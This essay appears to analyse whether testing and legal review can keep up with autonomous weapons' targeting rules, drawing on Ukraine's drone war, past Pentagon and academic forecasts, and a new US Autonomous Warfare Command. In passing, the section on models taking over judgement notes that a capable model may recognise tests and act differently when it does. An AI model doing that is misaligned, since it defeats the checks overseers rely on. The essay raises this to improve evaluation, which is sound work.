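| What changes | A possible measure | How it can mislead |
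|---|---|---|
| More conditions in the rule | Number of facts the rule tests before an attack | A reckless rule tests very few |
| More situations to test | Share of moments on real missions that resemble nothing in the test library | Testers decide what counts as a resemblance |
| More machines per supervisor | Attack proposals that each supervisor receives per hour | Proposals arrive in bunches |
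| Less time per decision | Seconds between the choice of a target and the last moment when someone could stop the attack | An average hides the shortest cases |
| More learned software | Share of the rule's conditions that depend on a learned component | One condition can matter more than all the others |

Counting conditions is the least reliable of these measures. The reported rule for the ten drones near Bakhmut had only two conditions, which made it easy to write but hard to justify. Measuring what a rule leaves out would be more useful. Military lawyers could judge a set of scenes and list every fact that affected their verdicts, and engineers could count how many of those facts the rule tests. If the lawyers relied on 25 facts and the rule tests 5, people have to settle the other 20 through mission limits. A newer rule might test 10 facts but be used in a town where the lawyers need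 60, so it would leave out 50 facts instead of 20 despite testing twice as many.

People can also easily misjudge how much of a system's software is learned. Arkin's ethical governor had no learned logic, but a real version could get nearly all the facts it relied on from learned recognition software.

Supervisors' workload can grow even if the machines don't change. If each drone proposes one attack every 20 minutes, an operator with four drones has five minutes for each proposal. With 60 drones, the operator has 20 seconds, roughly the time it takes to judge a clear case. Even with 30 drones, an operator who spends 20 seconds on each proposal is busy half the time, so if proposals arrive at random, about half of them have to wait.

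Armed forces don't publish these figures, so forecasts of difficulty rely on indirect signs.

### How older forecasts have fared

In December 2008, Lin and colleagues noted that Congress had called for a third of America's deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. The country missed both deadlines. In 2018, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042* still described robots accompanying crewed fighting vehicles as a medium-term possibility.

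The number of military robots grew quickly anyway, but mostly through much cheaper machines. The United States had sent over 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan by 2007, according to press reports cited by Lin and colleagues. Ukraine now uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, according to CSIS, though most are small and many are meant to be used only once.

The US Air Force's planners expected automated flight to advance more slowly than it did and staffing needs to fall faster. Their plan for 2009 to 2047 listed automated aerial refuelling among the technologies for 2025 and later, but *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019) records that an American X-47B drone did it in 2015. The planners also wanted one pilot and four sensor operators to handle four aircraft by 2010, at least during undemanding parts of a flight. In Ukraine, a strike by one small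 piloted drone still takes three to six people, although a strike under fire is harder than cruising. The Air Force replaced the 38-year plan with *RPA Vector* (2014) after about five years.

Weapons that choose their own targets arrived earlier than some people expected. Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Unravels the Ethics of Killer Robots* (2015) included a forecast that robotic weapons would probably be able to pick and attack targets, including people, "within a few decades, perhaps sooner". If the developer's account is accurate, the test near Bakhmut took place about nine years later. Arkin and others had said in the New York Times' *A Soldier, Taking Orders From Its Ethical Judgment Center* (2008) that such robots were only a matter of time, because the technology was cheap and spreading. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia fit that prediction well, since their computers cost a few hundred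 dollars.

The ability already existed in a very narrow setting. Lin and colleagues described a South Korean sentry gun with an automatic mode, built for the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea. The gun didn't need to tell friend from foe, because its users presumed that anyone who entered the zone was an enemy. That presumption made the engineering easy, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

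Evidence that software can restrain such weapons has been much slower to appear. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin was "convinced" that robots would eventually behave more ethically than soldiers. That forecast has no deadline, so no event can refute it. In 2017, he predicted that ethical software would reach the battlefield in a decade or two, which means between 2027 and 2037.

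Lin and colleagues also expected robots to stay in specific jobs, such as patrolling a border or using lethal force on a "carefully circumscribed battlefield", and concluded that programming in the relevant basic rules would be enough at first. They were partly right. Much of the software still has a narrow task, but it now operates in less restricted settings. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had reportedly been trained to find one type of object, a propane tank, but it searched for it in a city.

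They were less accurate about where the most complex software would run. In one of their scenarios, a ground robot estimates how many fighters are in a house by combining sound, heat, ground movement and reports from aircraft. Ukraine combines many kinds of sensor data, but largely in its Delta software rather than inside a single robot. A reviewer who had been preparing since 2008 to inspect smarter robots could have overlooked the software that assigns their targets.

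They warned that nobody would know exactly which mistakes autonomous robots make until the robots had made them, and that warning has held up well. For example, few test plans would have included a drone that hits a wall on its way to a gas tank and kills three people nearby.

In September 2019, Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal judged that systems matching human intelligence were unlikely in the coming decade. Their study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies drew on published literature and a session in which experts discussed four fictional scenarios. The forecast has almost three years left and looks much less likely to hold than it did. General-purpose models now match or beat professionals at much written and technical work, although they still make perceptual mistakes that few people would.

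Machines could fly, navigate and find objects earlier than many planners expected, while restraint and policy lagged. The 2018 roadmap forecast a substantial revision of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 by late 2017, but the revision appeared in 2023. Half a dozen forecasts are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason to expect the next generation of weapons to arrive before the methods for checking them.

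### How fast autonomous forces are growing

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. In October 2025, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities.

These figures count drones, most of which are not autonomous weapons. People steer most small attack drones, and Shahed-type drones usually fly to coordinates set by people. No public data show what share of drones select their own targets. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes AI-enhanced drones as capable of attacking a target "that was not predetermined", but that assessment doesn't cover how often they are used that way.

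Reviewers' work could grow quickly because there are so many types of drone. If one in ten of Ukraine's roughly 400 types had target-selecting software, and engineers updated that software monthly for each type, reviewers would receive about 480 new versions a year, or about two every working day.

American spending plans have grown even faster. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that buys drones for all the services, started in late 2025 with $225 million. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly 240 times as much, at $54 billion. Congress can cut the request, and some of the money could pay for testing. But Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by shrinking the Pentagon's test office, which is less than 1% of the request.

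Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is meant to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing it to start on 1 October 2027. A memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, requires the team to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December and sets 7 January as the deadline for sending the president a nominee for commander.

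A new unified combatant command needs legislation. According to the memorandum, if Congress doesn't pass it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". An organization called the Autonomous Warfare Command will therefore probably exist by the target date, but perhaps without all the powers Hegseth wants.

The command could make decision rules easier or harder to check. New career fields in robotics should produce people who understand the machines well enough to question them, and a single headquarters could maintain one library of test scenes for every service. But Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units, which would work with entrepreneurs in fast cycles. This could produce many local versions of the same weapon. The memorandum's description of the command's mission emphasises building cost-effective systems quickly and in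 large numbers, and doesn't mention testing or legal review. Other offices handle those tasks and would need more staff as the command's output grew.

### Forecasts that reach the 2040s

C4ISRNET's *New military drone roadmap ambivalent on killer robots* (2018) reports that a chart in the Pentagon's roadmap schedules an armed robotic "wingman" for some time between 2029 and 2042. The machine would do most of the identifying, tracking and ranking of targets, and a person would decide whether to attack. The Department of Defense also expected machines with human-like learning and decision-making by 2042, when the roadmap ends.

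In 2018 the department wrote that it had no weapon that could search for, select and attack targets without an operator's input. Its ships' guns already fired by themselves, but they didn't search for targets. Much smaller drones in Ukraine now do some of the wingman's work, and Russia's V2U reportedly does it without a human decision. So the most outdated part of the schedule may be its assumption that a person would still make the final decision.

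| Due | Forecast or target |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | The Autonomous Warfare Command reaches its first working stage |
| September 2029 | No system matches human intelligence before this date (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal thought one unlikely) |
| 2027–2037 | Armed forces use ethical software on the battlefield (Arkin) |
| 2029–2042 | An armed wingman enters use, with a human decision to attack (Department of Defense) |
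| By 2042 | Unmanned systems have human-like intelligence (Department of Defense) |
| By 2047 | Machines complete the decision cycle in microseconds or less, with people monitoring (US Air Force planners in 2009) |

The two American plans are weak evidence about the 2040s. Officials wrote them to guide spending, so they mix predictions with things the services hoped to buy. The plans give dates but no probabilities. The roadmap even states, years before anyone could run the tests, that the performance of unmanned systems "can and will be shown to meet all ethical requirements" of the law and the rules of engagement.

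Most other forecasters also have a stake in what they predict. The US Army funded Arkin's early work, and the Navy funded the report by Lin and colleagues, who wrote that they wanted to guide research on military robots, not hold it back. The Dutch defence ministry funded the Hague study. CSIS received no direct sponsorship for its paper, but the paper argues for building autonomous forces faster. Campaigners for a ban have the opposite incentive, because forecasts of uncontrollable machines help their case.

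Project Meridian, a new American effort to forecast which technologies the armed forces will need for future wars, has similar problems. Hegseth announced it together with the command. According to Vincent, its co-directors are Elon Musk, the former politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril. Readers have reason to check whether the project's conclusions favour its directors' products.

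Forecasts for the 2050s deserve even less confidence. The 2008 scenarios were set 18 years ahead, in 2026, and were wrong about where the most advanced software would run. The year 2050 is 24 years away, and AI is changing much faster than it was in 2008.

### Three expectations

People who accept all these figures can still disagree about how the work of writing decision rules will change. Some expect it to become too difficult for any method of checking to keep up. Others expect more capable models to make the judgements that nobody could write down as rules, so that the work shifts from writing rules to checking the models' judgement. A more conservative view is that armed forces will limit the difficulty by keeping the tasks narrow. The table compares these views for each of the four sources of difficulty.

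| Source of difficulty | Difficulty outruns checking | Models take over judgement | Tasks stay narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied surroundings | Test scenes stop resembling missions | Models can use facts that nobody listed, if they receive them | People exclude most of the variety |
| More possible actions | Long plans become impossible to check in full | Models rank the options and reviewers audit the ranking | The machine has few options |
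| Interacting machines | Tests leave out the enemy's machines | Shared errors and poor teamwork remain | Interactions still grow with numbers |
| Learned components | Updates arrive faster than test results | Nearly the whole rule is learned | Engineers fix small classifiers before launch |

### If difficulty outruns checking

Lin and colleagues argued that in a very limited setting, designers can foresee a robot's options and program a response to each. This stops working when the robot has more freedom, meets influences that nobody anticipated, and responds to new inputs in ways its engineers can no longer predict. Lin and colleagues expected the choices open to such machines to "eventually outstrip" any simple control system.

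Whether checking falls behind depends on two growth rates. If the work that needs checking grows by a fraction $g$ each year and the capacity to check it grows by $h$, then

$$\frac{\text{share checked after } t \text{ years}}{\text{share checked now}} = \left(\frac{1+h}{1+g}\right)^t$$

If the work doubles every two years ($g \approx 0.41$) and capacity grows by 20% a year, then in ten years reviewers will be able to check only about a fifth of the share they check today. If better simulators double capacity every year instead, the ratio of capacity to work will be 32 times what it is today. There are no public data on either rate, so the evidence doesn't support confident claims that checking must fail or must keep up.

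The argument is most convincing for interacting machines, especially the enemy's, and for learned components that engineers retrain every week.

The case for expecting the task to get harder is weaker for varied surroundings. More variety doesn't by itself raise the number of failure-free trials needed to support a claimed failure rate, as long as the trials are a fair sample of real missions. But it does make a fair sample harder to draw, especially when the next war is in an unfamiliar place.

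The argument also assumes that armed forces will keep using machines they can't check, though accidents sometimes stop them. In April 2008, news reports said that several armed American ground robots in Iraq had been withdrawn after turning their guns towards friendly soldiers. Later reports denied this but admitted malfunctions during development. Commanders have strong reasons to withdraw a weapon that endangers friendly troops, but weaker ones when the victims are civilians in enemy territory. Accidents may therefore not stop the use of the weapons that most need restraint.

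### If models take over the judgement

The example of soldiers who follow a leaflet's instructions for surrendering shows why this is plausible. A language model could recognise their surrender without a specific rule if it were given the text of the leaflet and a description of what the camera had recorded.

Progress has been fast. In 2018 the Department of Defense wrote that AI could not yet reason coherently about ethics across the range of situations that armed forces meet. Eight years later, the best model in the *WARBENCH* tests complied with legal limits in 92% of the situations where those limits applied. Models will probably surpass that level before the 2040s.

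Reviewers' work would then change from defining surrender to checking whether the model's verdicts on a set of cases fall within the range of verdicts that several military lawyers give. They would reword each case to see whether the model's verdict changes, and include cases that neither the lawyers nor the model had seen. Where the lawyers disagree widely, someone with authority would still have to choose a verdict.

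This kind of checking isn't obviously easier than writing rules. To get from an 8% failure rate to one failure in 10,000, a model would have to fail 800 times less often, and testers would still need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the claim. A more capable model may also be better at recognising when it is being tested. Good judgement also can't make up for outdated records.

Lin and colleagues also pointed out that if designers could predict what a robot would learn, they could simply program it. A model is useful for judgements that nobody could write down as rules, but the problem is that nobody can fully predict those judgements either.

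Armies already rely on people they can't fully predict. A new lieutenant starts with small responsibilities and gets larger ones after doing well. An army could do the same with a model, but copies of one model share its blind spots, and each software update in effect replaces an experienced officer with a new one.

Drones can carry only small models, so models will probably take over judgement first at headquarters, where they can advise on targets or veto them. Machines without a radio link will probably come later.

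### If tasks stay narrow

Most of the military robot systems known in 2019 were not built to attack. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal cite an estimate from that year that 30% of about 500 systems were for the use of force, and that 45% of those, or about 14% of the total, were for offensive use. The systems not meant for force had jobs such as carrying supplies, scouting or helping the wounded. The estimate predates the dominance of drones in the war in Ukraine, and a count of systems doesn't show how many machines of each kind are in use.

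Narrow tasks also make military sense. A drone that attacks only other drones is cheaper to build and test than one that must interpret a street scene, and its targets have no crews. Defence against drones is growing quickly, so a large share of new autonomous weapons could have fairly simple rules.

"Narrow" can describe either what a machine attacks or where it operates, but only limits on where it operates protect the people nearby. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was narrow only in its target profile.

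Limiting each machine to a narrow task also doesn't stop interactions between machines from multiplying. A thousand simple interceptors over one city can chase the same target or drop debris on the same street. And if an armed force has hundreds of specialized machines, commanders have to choose the right one for each mission, often in a hurry.

The main threat to this expectation is a war that one side is losing. A navy gives up little by keeping its interceptors over open sea, but an army under heavy jamming gives up many attacks if it keeps its drones out of towns, especially when its enemy doesn't. Russia and Ukraine have both reportedly tried weapons that choose their own targets, which suggests that restraint may not last in a long war.

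The three expectations could each come true in a different place. Tasks will probably stay narrow for years over open sea. Models are most likely to take over judgement in headquarters, which have large computers and lawyers on hand. Checking is most likely to fall behind over towns near a front line, where surroundings vary, both sides' machines meet, and engineers update the software under pressure.

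### Evidence that would tell them apart

Some figures would help to show which expectation is coming true:

- **The delay between an update and its test results.** If engineers release a new version every week and independent results take two months, checking has already fallen behind.
- **The causes of accidents and near misses.** A growing share from combinations of machines that testers never tried together would also show that checking is losing ground.
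- **Models' verdicts on disguised cases.** If they stay within the lawyers' range on new cases that look like ordinary work, the case for letting models judge becomes much stronger. If agreement drops whenever testers hide the signs of a test, it becomes much weaker.
- **The places and targets that officials approve.** Approvals limited to the sea, deserts and uncrewed targets would support the view that tasks stay narrow. Frequent waivers for towns would count against it.
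- **Wrong proposals that operators reject in exercises.** If operators catch the same share with 30 drones as with four, better software is offsetting the larger workload. If the share falls, human approval is becoming a formality.

Armed forces could publish most of these as yearly totals without revealing where any particular weapon may fly. American senators will soon be able to ask for them, because the Senate must confirm the first commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command.
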